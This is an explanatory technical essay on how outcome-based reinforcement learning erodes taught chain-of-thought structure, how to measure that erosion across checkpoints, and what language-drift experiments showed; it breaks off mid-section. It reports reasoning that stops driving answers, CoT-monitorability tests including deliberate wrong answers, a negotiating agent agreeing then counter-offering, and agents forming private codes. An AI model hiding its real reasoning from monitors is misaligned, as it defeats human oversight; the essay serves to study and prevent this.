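# How training choices preserve or erode supervised reasoning structure under outcome-based reinforcement learning

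## What supervised reasoning structure is and why outcome training can change it

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution it computes from the text so far. On hard problems, most current models write out some reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers often want that reasoning to take a particular form, such as a plan followed by its steps, a fixed template, or a required language. The form may help the model solve the problem, and it helps readers find where a solution went wrong. Approved structure is the form of reasoning that people have endorsed and taught the model.

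Developers usually first fine-tune a model on worked examples to teach it an approved reasoning structure, then improve its results in a separate stage of reinforcement learning, which often rewards only correct final answers. Structure drift is a measurable move away from the approved structure during training, and erosion is drift in which the model loses that structure.

Take a model that people have taught to write a numbered plan, solve each step under its number, and then answer. Someone asks how much change is left from 30 dollars after buying four pens at 3 dollars and two notebooks at 5 dollars. The model writes:

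> Plan: (1) find the cost of the pens; (2) find the cost of the notebooks; (3) subtract both from 30.
>
> 1. Four pens cost 4 × 3 = 12.
> 2. Two notebooks cost 2 × 5 = 10.
> 3. The change is 30 − 12 − 10 = 8.
>
> Answer: 8.

The closest published counterpart is *PLAN-TUNING* (2025), which used a large model to write five candidate plans for each problem in two mathematics training sets. It kept the plans that both scored at least 80 with an automatic verifier and led to the right answer, then fine-tuned smaller models on the plan, step-by-step execution and answer, in that order. *Plan Then Action* (2025) similarly trains a model to write an analytic plan before its detailed reasoning, and does this before reinforcement learning begins.

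Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate expert examples by raising the probability of each next token the expert wrote. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training after pretraining, reports that after a few thousand examples the model's output picks up their format, their phrasing and the general shape of a good answer. If those examples open with a plan, the model becomes likely, but not certain, to open with one too, and later training can change that probability like any other.

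### Three ways to lose the structure

The most obvious loss is that the model stops using the form. When asked about the pens, it now writes only "12 and 10 make 22, so 8".

Structure can also be lost less visibly, when the model keeps the format but the labels no longer mean what they did. For example, the model might open every solution with the same three numbered lines (understand, compute, check) and then do all the arithmetic under number 1. The "2" would no longer mark the second subtask of a plan for that problem, but a program that looks for a numbered list would not detect the change.

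The reasoning can also keep its form and meaning while the answer stops depending on it. For example, the model writes a plan that suits the problem and puts each step under its number, but it would still answer 8 if someone deleted the steps.

Older work on agents that talk to each other in natural language made similar distinctions. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) lists structural drift ("is it a cat?" becomes "is cat?"), semantic drift ("an old teaching" comes to mean an old man) and functional drift (an agent agrees to one deal and then makes another trade). Functional drift corresponds only loosely to lost dependence, because it involves actions that contradict the words, whereas here the answer may agree with the steps without depending on them. In experiments in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019), a constraint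 that kept the agents' messages looking like English reduced drift somewhat but did not preserve their meaning.

Reasoning models provide more direct evidence of lost dependence. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with outcome rewards on 40 puzzle-like tasks. They cut the reasoning short at each point and measured how much the probability of the model's final answer changed. This measure fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 18 it ended below 0.1, close to the level at which cutting the reasoning makes no difference. These results show that dependence can decline under outcome rewards. But the model had ordinary instruction tuning and no approved decomposition, so they don't establish how often dependence on a taught plan would decline. Dependence may also be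 incomplete before reinforcement learning begins. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) compared its method with models fine-tuned, without any reinforcement learning, to plan first and solve second, and observed that the solving stage may partly depart from the plan.

### How a reward for the answer reaches the plan

In reinforcement learning, the model samples complete responses, called rollouts, a grader scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer or result. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) formally defines it as a reward that depends on no part of the rollout except its last token. A process reward depends on the reasoning steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) found that outcome feedback gets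 final answers right with fewer labels, but that keeping reasoning errors low requires process feedback or some approximation of it.

The update follows the policy gradient. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x, and R for the reward. Then

∇J = E[ R(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

where J is the expected reward and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in the model's parameters that makes y more probable. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the reward multiplies the push on each of them: the word "Plan", the numerals, the line breaks and the multiplication alike.

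Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, replaces the raw reward with a comparison. The model writes a group of rollouts for the same prompt, and each gets the advantage

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose the group has eight rollouts, four with the numbered plan and four without. Two of the rollouts with the plan reach the right answer, as do three of those without it. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation about 0.484, so every correct rollout has an advantage of +0.77 and every wrong one −1.29. Every token in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage. The opening word "Plan" therefore gets two positive advantages and two larger negative ones, a net of −1.03, which pushes its probability down even though the plan may have had nothing to do with either failure.

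According to *SAEPO* (2026), this assigns credit across rollouts but does not separate the contributions of tokens within one. The reward alone is not enough to separate them. *Towards Revealing the Effectiveness of Small-Scale Fine-tuning in R1-style Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Gao and Wu, 2025) points out that a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per response, and that bit may have to cover hundreds of tokens.

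This kind of training affects structural tokens. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked a model's internal features during GRPO and found that the ones that strengthened as reward rose corresponded mostly to paragraph breaks, markdown and the delimiters between reasoning steps. Because the reward also favoured an output format, the finding shows how readily such features change but is weaker evidence of how a pure outcome reward would change them.

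### When the plan helps, costs or makes no difference

Whether outcome training preserves or erodes the plan depends mainly on how often the model succeeds when it writes the plan, compared with how often it succeeds at the same point in training when it doesn't.

If the plan raises the chance of success, outcome training keeps it without further help. *PLAN-TUNING* gives some evidence that plans help in mathematics, since its plan-trained models beat baselines trained without plans by about 7% on average on two standard benchmarks. But that result compares separately trained models. Within a single model, rollouts with a plan might have a smaller advantage over rollouts without one, or might do worse. The benefit can also disappear during training, because a decomposition that a weak model needs may not help once the model is stronger. On a matrix-manipulation task, Yu and colleagues saw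 accuracy improve while the written reasoning collapsed into high-level plans and partial restatements of the question.

If the plan lowers the chance of success, outcome training favors rollouts without it. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) describes this process for a required language. Rollouts that switched to English solved problems more reliably, so they earned positive advantages and made English more likely. In one run, the switch was abrupt. A plan can also reduce reward without harming the reasoning. Chen and colleagues gave credit only to correct answers within a length limit, and under such a rule planning tokens will push some correct solutions over the limit.

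The neutral case is harder to predict, and it is probably not rare. On the tasks where Yu and colleagues found the reasoning both unused and uninformative, models trained to answer without reasoning did about as well as models trained to reason. The outcome reward does nothing to preserve a neutral structure. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that once a model gives only correct responses, the objective has the same value whether the model spreads its probability over many solutions or always writes the same one.

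Even when planned and unplanned rollouts succeed equally often, sampling noise can lead an update to favour one of them. If both succeed 65% of the time and a group contains four of each, one form will come out ahead by luck in about 71% of groups, and the update will favour it. Theorists disagree about the cumulative effect. Lochab and colleagues derive a systematic effect in which the more common of two correct solutions gains on the rarer one in proportion to the gap between them. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, find that under GRPO the ratio between two correct solutions stays the same on average and drifts randomly only because of small-batch noise. The results differ because the two analyses model the update differently. Lochab and colleagues take ordinary gradient steps on the scores that determine the probabilities, while Ruiz Luyten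 and van der Schaar use replicator dynamics, from evolutionary theory, in which a response's probability grows in proportion to its current size and its relative score. Neither model matches a real network exactly. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that GRPO and two related methods drive a model's mix of strategies toward concentration, under conditions that it calls mild.

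If Lochab and colleagues are right, a well-taught neutral plan that appears in 95% of correct rollouts should tend to become entrenched. If Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar are right, being common does not protect it. Either way, a form that becomes rare has difficulty becoming common again, because training can only reinforce what the model samples. A form used in 1% of rollouts has about an 8% chance of appearing at least once in a group of eight rollouts.

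Small experiments show arbitrary choices settling in this way. Lochab and colleagues started a toy model with equal probabilities on its correct outputs, and GRPO amplified whichever output happened to be overrepresented in the samples until it dominated. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small model that mixed two styles of quotation mark in its code settled on one of them during reinforcement learning, although the choice seems unlikely to affect the answer.

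Side pressures can also move a neutral structure, and unlike noise, they push in a consistent direction for a while. The GRPO objective in *DeepSeekMath* divides each rollout's contribution by its length, so tokens in shorter rollouts get a larger push, up in successes and down in failures. Whether this favors plans depends on how long the successes and failures that contain them are. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that chains of thought shortened early in training under some rewards. It suggests, without claiming a full explanation, that shorter chains may at first correlate with better predictions and that training acts on that correlation. Anything that shortens responses puts a plan at risk, because a model can drop the plan and still answer. Developers can add other pressures, such as a reward for the steps or a penalty for diverging from a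 reference model.

### A two-class illustration

A small model illustrates how quickly training would remove a structure that lowers the success rate. The numbers are invented for illustration. Let q be the share of rollouts that contain the numbered plan. Rollouts succeed with probability 0.60 with the plan and 0.70 without it. Training can adjust only the log-odds of writing a plan, z = log(q / (1 − q)).

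A rollout with the plan pushes z up by (1 − q) when it succeeds, and a rollout without it pushes z down by q. Weighting each by how often it occurs and succeeds gives the average rate of change:

dz/dt = q · 0.60 · (1 − q) − (1 − q) · 0.70 · q = q(1 − q)(0.60 − 0.70).

The factor q(1 − q) is 0.25 when half the rollouts have the plan and 0.0475 when 95% do, so the log-odds fall about five times faster at q = 0.5 than at q = 0.95. At the start, few rollouts lack a plan, so planned rollouts are seldom outscored by unplanned ones. The decline speeds up as unplanned rollouts become more common, then slows again when plans are rare. Integrating the equation from 95% down to 5% divides the time as follows.

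| Share of rollouts with the plan | Part of the total time |
|---|---|
| 95% to 90% | 23% |
| 90% to 75% | 17% |
| 75% to 50% | 10% |
| 50% to 25% | 10% |
| 25% to 10% | 17% |
| 10% to 5% | 23% |

The curve is S-shaped. Falling from 95% to 90% takes longer than falling from 75% to 25%, so a developer who checks early and sees a drop from 95% to 92% could wrongly conclude that the structure is stable. More thorough initial fine-tuning delays the fall but doesn't prevent it. A model that starts at 99% takes about 4.4 times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 95%. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, roughly doubles the speed and leaves the curve's shape almost unchanged.

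This is the simplest case of a well-studied setting, in which a softmax policy chooses among fixed options. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that a policy trained with the expected update converges to the single best option, which here is to write no plan, and that its shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates.

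The illustration holds the success rates at 0.60 and 0.70, but in real training they would change, since a model gets better at whatever it practises. The gap could widen as unplanned rollouts take over, or close as the model improves generally. The length of the slow start depends on the assumed form of the update. Under the replicator dynamics of Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, the log-odds fall at a constant rate, which still gives an S-shaped curve, but the first five points take 13% of the time instead of 23%. The illustration is also a poor guide to the case of equal success rates, because it has no average push there, whereas the analysis by Lochab and colleagues has one that favours the majority form. Finally, the illustration treats every prompt alike. In the analysis in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, what happens to a strategy on one problem depends on updates from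 all the others, so a plan that helps on hard problems could fade because easy ones do not need it.

An experiment by Zhao and colleagues contradicts the illustration. They pretrained 150-million-parameter models on mathematical data in two code formats. In one run, the model initially wrote 62% of its answers in one format and 28% in the other, but it switched to the rarer, more accurate format within the first pass over the training problems. The researchers then doubled the pretraining data in the more common format. The starting shares were similar and the rarer format was again more accurate, but this time the more common format became dominant and accuracy fell. Success rates and starting shares alone cannot explain both runs.

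q measures only whether the plan is present, so it could stay at 0.95 through an entire run even if the plans turned into boilerplate or the answers stopped depending on them.

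## Measuring whether the structure survives from checkpoint to checkpoint

Structure fidelity is how far a model's reasoning still has, and uses, the approved structure, measured on a fixed set of prompts. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, and can follow fidelity by putting the same questions to each copy:

1. Set aside prompts that the model will never train on, and sort them by difficulty. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested chess models on 1,480 puzzles in five difficulty bins, and let no board position appear in both the training and the test sets.
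2. Fix the decoding settings: the sampling temperature, the token limit and the number of responses per prompt.
3. Score the fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning begins, and do it twice with different random seeds. The gap between the two scores shows how much the number moves when nothing has changed.
4. Score the saved checkpoints with the same prompts, settings, parser and judge, preferably in one shuffled batch that hides which checkpoint wrote what.
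5. Report fidelity beside accuracy, response length and problem difficulty, since each of these can move the score without any loss of structure.

The harder decision is what to score. The measures that are easiest to run check only surface features of the text, while testing whether the model uses its reasoning requires experiments on every response.

### The surface of the text

Parser compliance is the share of responses that pass a rule. For the plan model, the rule could require a line that opens with "Plan", at least two numbered items, a numbered step for each item, and an answer. A parser is fast and gives the same result every time, but it cannot distinguish a real plan from boilerplate. It can also fail a response for writing "1)" instead of "1.", so someone should read a sample of the failures. Some formats let a parser measure more than compliance. Shen and colleagues taught their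 models to reason by writing out a tree of possible continuations, with a marker between branches, so a program could count the tree's branches and measure its depth exactly.

For a required language, the usual measure is the share of the reasoning written in it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran a language identifier on each sentence of the reasoning. This share should be reported alongside accuracy, because accuracy can stay nearly the same while the language changes. A 32-billion-parameter model told to think in French used French for 5% of its reasoning and got 73% of general-knowledge questions right. When they started its reasoning with a short French sentence instead, it used French for 97% and got 75% right. In Yoruba, the same method raised a smaller model's compliance from 16% to 97% and cut its accuracy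 from 26% to 8%. Counting tokens instead of sentences gives long sentences more weight. Neither count shows whether the text makes sense, and the score can change with the amount of algebra, which belongs to no particular language.

A frozen language model, one that receives no further training, can score how ordinary the text is. The score is the average log-probability that it gives each token:

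L = (1/T) · Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt, y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the response, and p is the frozen model's probability. This detects broken grammar and stray symbols that a parser ignores. But predictable text scores well, so a model that wrote the same stock plan for every question could improve its score. The score also misses changes of meaning like those in the visual-grounding experiments.

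A judge model can also rate readability, for instance on a scale of 1 to 5. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that reasoning can be uninformative either because the relevant information is missing or because the reader cannot understand it. A readability rating detects only the second problem. A fluent plan unrelated to the answer would get the top score, and a strong judge may understand compressed notes that a person could not.

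### Labelled steps and graphs

Some methods label what each sentence of the reasoning does. Several recent ones adapt the work of Alan Schoenfeld, who in the 1980s analysed recordings of people thinking aloud as they worked on mathematics problems. *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (2025) turned his categories into a guidebook with seven labels for sentences and three for paragraphs. In *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) used eight sentence labels: read, analyze, plan, implement, explore, verify, monitor and answer. They first tested GPT-5 on 7,067 sentences that people had labelled, and it agreed with them 86% of the time. They then had it label 410,991 sentences from 15 models. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) trained a classifier on these labels to apply them to every response in a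 comparison of training methods.

That comparison uses the fraction of tokens that moves from one label to another, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in share. This fraction is about 14% when calculated from Li and colleagues' data for a 1.5-billion-parameter model before and after training to control response length. Shares can mislead when response length changes. In the same pair of models, the share of tokens labeled as planning rose from 4.2% to 6.0%, but the number of these tokens fell from 416 per response to 147 because responses shrank by three quarters. A report should therefore give counts as well as shares. Two responses can also have the same shares but with the labels in a different order, so Li and colleagues compared short sequences of labels as well.

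These labels describe free-form mathematical reasoning. They can show that a model still plans, but not that step 2 carries out item 2 of its plan. A study of approved decompositions would need its own labels, and would need to check them against human judgement.

*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) represents a response as a graph, with an arrow wherever one step depends on another, which makes branches and merges visible. In the pens-and-notebooks problem, each of the two costs would have an arrow to the subtraction. If the model did all the arithmetic under number 1, as in the earlier example, those arrows would disappear. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) builds similar graphs and associates wrong answers with broken dependencies, such as taking a step before its prerequisite has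 appeared. The arrows show how steps in the text depend on each other, but they do not establish that the model needed those steps to reach its answer.

### Correct steps

Step correctness is the share of responses in which every written step is right. It is most informative when measured only on responses with correct final answers. Responses with wrong answers usually contain a wrong step, so a score over all responses would mostly track final-answer accuracy.

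Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, run a related test on problems with only a few possible routes to the solution, such as those that require one of a small set of theorems. When the model answers correctly, they check whether its reasoning shows one of those routes. A model could still write correct steps to accompany an answer it reached some other way.

### Whether the answer depends on the steps

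A tester can check whether the model's answer depends on a reasoning step by changing that step and letting the model finish. In the pens problem, the tester could change the result of step 1 from 12 to 14. If the model then answers 6, it used the changed result. If it answers 8, it either ignored the step or noticed the mistake.

Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, ran tests of this kind on models that write a long draft before they answer. They planted misleading steps in the draft and looked at its conclusion, counting an open correction as faithful if the model kept its original conclusion. They also defined draft-to-answer faithfulness, which has two parts:

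- Draft reliance is the share of cases in which the model gives the same answer whether it must answer straight after the draft or may explain itself first.
- Draft-answer consistency is the share of cases in which the final answer matches the draft's conclusion after a tester has rewritten that conclusion.

One pair of their models comes close to isolating the effect of reinforcement learning, because the second model is the first after further training with verifiable rewards. Draft-answer consistency fell from 40.8% to 29.9% on difficult science questions and from 81.8% to 49.6% on factual ones. Results on the planted-step test barely changed, going from 57.8% to 55.9% on the science questions and from 68.0% to 68.2% on the factual ones. Someone who ran only the planted-step test would have concluded that training had not affected dependence.

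The fall in consistency may be partly benign, because some of the rewritten conclusions had no support in the draft, and a model that relied on its earlier steps should reject them. This probably doesn't explain the whole fall, since consistency also fell when the tester supplied a plausible justification. In the condition where the model could explain itself first, it fell from 90.3% to 58.7% on the factual questions. However, the factual set had only 88 questions, and the comparison covers a single pair of models.

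Another approach is to test what a reader can learn from the reasoning. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan and colleagues give a second model the reasoning and ask it to predict something about the first model's behaviour, such as whether a hint in the prompt changed the answer. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real cases that the reader flags, and the true-negative rate (TNR) is the share of other cases that it correctly leaves alone. Then

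g-mean² = TPR × TNR.

A reader that guesses at random scores 0.25 on g-mean², the product of the true positive and true negative rates. The F1 score also depends on how common the behaviour is, which training can change. A reader with both rates at 0.99 has an F1 of 0.99 when half the cases are positive, but about 0.66 when one in a hundred is. Its g-mean² is 0.98 in both cases.

Tests with hints need a correction, because the model would sometimes have given the hinted answer anyway. Suppose it gives that answer in 40% of samples with the hint and 10% without. The hint then accounts for three quarters of those answers in the hinted samples. If the reader flags 60% of them, the corrected true-positive rate is 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80. Multiplying this by a true-negative rate of 0.95 gives a g-mean² of 0.76.

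A model that dropped its numbered plan but still explained itself openly would do well on g-mean², so the measure cannot replace a check of the approved form. It also may not measure whether the answer depends on the reasoning. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) tracked g-mean² and draft-to-answer faithfulness across GRPO checkpoints of two small models. The two measures moved together on most tasks for one model and less reliably for the other. Checkpoints with a higher g-mean² tended to put more attention weight on the prompt when they answered, and often less on the reasoning. The researchers warn that a high score could come from sensitivity to the prompt, with the reasoning as a plausible-looking rationalization.

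### Whether the measures move together

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, tested whether training a model to do better on one measure of faithfulness also improves its scores on the others. Most of their measures are contextual, which means they alter the text, for instance by cutting the reasoning short, paraphrasing it, replacing it with filler or inserting a mistake. Their parametric measure changes the model itself by making it unlearn the knowledge behind a step, then checks whether the answer changes.

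For each question, they sampled several chains of thought, scored them on one measure, and trained the model either to imitate the best or to prefer the best to the worst. Then they scored the trained model on the other measures. They did this with three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on two multiple-choice datasets.

The two kinds of measure mostly rose together. Training on a contextual measure raised the parametric one in 40 of 48 combinations, and training on the parametric measure raised contextual ones in 47 of 55. The text-altering measures agreed less with each other. Training on one raised another in 96 of 144 combinations, compared with about half expected from random changes. Training on planted mistakes lowered the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because a paraphrase test rewards answers that stay the same, while a planted-mistake test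 rewards answers that change.

This is a good reason to report more than one measure of dependence, but it does not predict what outcome training will do. Sun and colleagues trained for faithfulness and did not use GRPO, so the measures could still fall together or separately when the reward depends only on the answer. The parametric measure is also unreliable for mathematics, because unlearning a number or an operator can disrupt unrelated problems. In *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought*, Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues found that unlearning irrelevant knowledge or shuffled words also produced substantial scores, so the measure seems to partly reflect side effects of unlearning.

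### A fall from 95% to 91%

Even a perfect measure has sampling error. Suppose the plan model answers 500 held-out prompts once each. Before reinforcement learning, 475 responses (95%) pass the parser, and at a later checkpoint 455 (91%) do. If the two sets of responses were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 500 + 0.91 × 0.09 / 500) = 0.016,

and the 95% confidence interval for the fall would run from 0.8 to 7.2 points. The fall is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

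Because both checkpoints are tested on the same prompts, a paired comparison usually gives a narrower interval. The width depends on how many prompts have a different result at the second checkpoint. If 30 of the 500 prompts lost the plan and 10 gained it, the standard error is √(30 + 10 − 20²/500) / 500 = 0.0125, and the interval is 1.5 to 6.5 points.

Suppose we count only correct answers, and accuracy rose from 60% to 70%. The earlier model got 300 prompts right and included a plan in 288 of those responses. The later model got 350 right and included a plan in 322. Compliance again fell by 4 points, but the two models didn't get all the same prompts right. On the 270 prompts that both got right, the later model dropped the plan on 11 and added one on 5, so compliance fell by 2.2 points.

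| Comparison | Before | After | Fall in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 prompts, as independent samples | 95.0% | 91.0% | 4.0 (0.8 to 7.2) |
| All 500 prompts, paired | 95.0% | 91.0% | 4.0 (1.5 to 6.5) |
| Correct answers at each checkpoint, as independent samples | 96.0% | 92.0% | 4.0 (0.4 to 7.6) |
| The 270 prompts correct at both, paired | 96.3% | 94.1% | 2.2 (−0.7 to 5.1) |

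The last interval includes zero. Much of the apparent loss among correct answers comes from the 80 newly solved problems, where 12 responses have no plan. The model may have learned to solve these problems without a plan, or it may never have planned much on problems of that kind. The earlier model's responses to the same 80 prompts would help show which explanation is right.

With 500 prompts and independent samples, the confidence interval for the early drop from 95% to 92% in the two-class illustration just includes zero. Halving the interval's width would take 2,000 prompts. Extra responses to the same prompts help less, because they tend to resemble one another. Testing many checkpoints also makes false alarms more likely. With ten separate tests at the 95% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is up to about 40%, even if nothing has changed.

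### What can look like drift

**Length and difficulty.** If responses grow but the token limit stays the same, more of them will stop before the answer line, and the parser will fail them even if the plan is intact. Shorter reasoning can also lower g-mean², since Guan and colleagues found that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor. Difficulty can have a larger effect than training. In Li and colleagues' data, the same DeepSeek-R1 model spent 3% of its tokens on reading the problem in an olympiad-level set and 22% in a grade-school set. Across all eight labels, about 30% of its tokens shifted from one label to another between the sets, roughly twice the shift that length training produced in the smaller model.

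Sampling checkpoints at different temperatures can create a false change in how often the model plans, because lower temperatures make likely tokens even more likely. In the simplest case, a single token decides whether the model writes a plan. A model that plans 95% of the time at temperature 1 will then plan 99.3% of the time at 0.6. Scoring the starting model at 0.6 and a later checkpoint at 1 would show a drop of about four points even if the model hadn't changed.

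Decoding settings can also hide a real fall. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju trained at temperature 1 but tested at temperature 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95. This top-p setting discards the least likely tokens once the others account for 95% of the probability. Under those test settings, the one-token model would write a plan every time until its rate at temperature 1 dropped to about 85%, so the fall from 95% to 91% would not show up. The effect would be less sharp with real prompts because they vary, but it is a reason to test at the training temperature as well.

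Changing the judge can change the score even when the responses are just as likely to contain plans. Suppose 95% of responses contain plans, the old judge detects 98% of them, and the new one detects 94%. If neither judge has false positives, the score drops from 93.1% to 89.3%. Developers can avoid this by storing all the responses and rescoring them with the new judge. Different judges can also rank checkpoints differently. When Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju compared g-mean² scores from two judges, the correlation was 0.98 on medical questions but only 0.62 on code. Keeping one judge does not entirely remove the problem, because its error rate can depend on the style of the response. GPT-5's labels matched human labels on 86% of sentences from reasoning models and 89% from other models.

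Guan and colleagues found that a drop in their own published results was false. In one of their tests, which gives the model a reason to answer wrongly on purpose, g-mean² appeared to fall late in a reinforcement-learning run. By then the prompt had little effect, but the original analysis had kept every problem with an estimated effect above zero. When there is no true effect, noise alone puts about half of the estimates above zero. Many of the wrong answers were therefore ordinary mistakes, with nothing for the reader to detect.

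*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* splits the samples for each problem, using 60% to decide whether the effect is clearly positive and the rest to compute the score. From about step 600, fewer than 10% of problems qualified, so the paper no longer reports a score for that part of the run. Any comparison that selects cases based on the model's own responses, such as one restricted to correct answers, also risks having too few qualifying cases.

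## What language drift in communicating agents showed about remedies

Before developers trained large models to reason with outcome rewards, researchers had found that task rewards could erode language learned through supervision. In experiments published between 2017 and 2021, small neural networks learned a natural language from human examples, then used it to talk to each other and were rewarded for success at a shared task. Their task scores often rose while their English lost its grammar or meaning, a problem called language drift. These experiments were the earliest controlled comparisons of remedies, and the researchers usually knew what each message was supposed to mean.

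*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) describes an early case of language drift in bargaining. The researchers collected 5,808 conversations in which two people divided a few books, hats and balls that each person valued differently. They trained a network to imitate the conversations, then used reinforcement learning to train it against a copy of itself, with its own points as the reward. When both copies learned, their messages diverged from human language. The researchers therefore froze the partner and made one supervised update on the human conversations after every four reinforcement-learning updates.

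The messages stayed readable. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts human text less well, rose only from 5.47 to 5.86. Against the imitation-trained network, the reinforcement-trained network went from a near tie to an average of 7.1 points against its opponent's 4.2. Against people, its average fell from 4.7 to 4.3, and the share of conversations that ended in a deal fell from 76.5% to 67.3%. A version that also simulated the rest of the conversation before each turn sometimes opened with "I agree" and then made a counter-offer. Lewis and colleagues report no run without the supervised updates, so their results can't separate the effect of those updates from that of the frozen partner.

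### Fluent English with the wrong meaning

*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* used a translation relay that made drift easy to measure. One network translated a French picture caption into English, and a second translated that English into German. The first network's reward was the log-probability that the second assigned to the correct German, and the second was trained directly on the correct German. Neither network was given the correct English at this stage, but the researchers had it, so they could score the intermediate English as well as the final German. They used BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely the word sequences in a translation match a reference.

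Both networks had first learned to translate by training on transcripts of talks. When they were then trained with the task reward alone, the German score rose from 16.3 to 24.5 and the English score fell from 27.2 to 12.4. One message ended with the word "table" six times in a row. In one run, the first network used "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions that should have mentioned a child, and the second network still wrote the German word for child. No training text linked "punk" with children, so the pair had developed this meaning during training.

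The first remedy added a reward for sounding like English:

R = log p(German | English) + β · log p_LM(English)

where p_LM is the probability from a separate language model and β sets the weight. With a language model trained on Wikipedia articles, the English score recovered to 21.6. But the network overused quotation marks, which are common in many language-modelling datasets, and it produced only 21% of the adjectives in the reference translations, compared with 32% when it had no such reward. An old man in a black jacket became an old man in a jacket.

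The second remedy added a reward for English that a separate model could match to the captioned picture. Alone, it barely helped (an English score of 14.2), but combined with the language-model reward it brought the English score to 23.7 and adjectives to 33%. The picture reward helped less when the language model was trained on captions instead of Wikipedia. It then raised the English score from 25.1 to 26.2, and scores varied by about a point between runs anyway. Some of the apparent benefit of grounding could therefore come from choosing better text for the language model.

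The researchers also tried rewarding each word for being likely English instead of scoring the whole message. This produced worse results, and they suspect the frequent language reward outweighed the task reward.

### Structural, semantic and pragmatic drift

In these translation experiments, fluency and meaning came apart. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, added pragmatic drift to the structural and semantic kinds and gave each its own measure:

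- Structural drift lowers a message's log-probability under a general language model.
- Semantic drift lowers its log-probability under a captioning model that sees the picture.
- Pragmatic drift occurs when the listener takes a message to mean something that a person would not. The gap between the trained listener's accuracy and a human listener's is a rough measure of it.

In the game, a speaker described one of two similar cartoon scenes and a listener had to pick the right one. The speaker began as a captioning model trained on human descriptions. The researchers then compared fine-tuning on the task reward alone, fine-tuning on the reward with a KL penalty for moving away from the original captioning model, and multi-task training, which optimized the captioning loss and the task reward together.

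Their own proposal was to leave the captioning model frozen. The model wrote 20 candidate captions, and the task reward trained only a small reranker that chose among them. The most successful reranker, called the noisy channel, combined the probability that the frozen model gave each caption with a learned estimate of how likely a listener was to pick the right scene after reading it.

People who read the original captions picked the right scene 78% of the time. Accuracy fell with every method that let the task reward change the captioning model, to 62% with the reward alone, 69% with the KL penalty and about 70% with multi-task training. It rose to 86% with the noisy-channel reranker. Each figure comes from 400 human judgements and has a standard error of about two points, so the gap between the KL penalty and multi-task training could be noise, but the reranker's lead is clear.

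The KL penalty restored fluency much more than usefulness. With the reward alone, the average log-probability of a message fell from −8.6 to −442, and with the penalty it was −11.8. The trained listener's accuracy did not predict human accuracy. One version of multi-task training reached 94% with its own listener but 71% with people.

Lazaridou and colleagues isolated pragmatic drift by having the speaker choose among captions that people had written, so that every message was fluent and true. When only the reranker learned from the reward, the trained listener scored 88% and human listeners scored 92%. When the image-processing parts of both agents learned too, the trained listener rose to 96% and human listeners fell to 88%. In one case the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes. People could only guess which scene was meant, but the trained listener picked correctly,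 so the two agents had attached some further meaning to the sentence.

Freezing the listener removes one source of such private codes. The researchers retrained four speakers against a fixed listener that had learned from human captions. Human accuracy rose from 69% to 75% for the speaker with the KL penalty and from 81% to 86% for a second type of reranker. It hardly changed for the noisy channel and fell from 71% to 68% for multi-task training.

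Reranking protects the language because the reward never changes the model that generates it, but the speaker can only choose from the frozen model's samples. Lazaridou and colleagues expect the method to do poorly with more general language models, whose samples may not suit the task at all.

### Seeded iterated learning

Lu and colleagues let the reward change the speaker, then filtered what it had learned. Their method, seeded iterated learning, works with a student pair and a teacher pair, each made up of a speaker and a listener:

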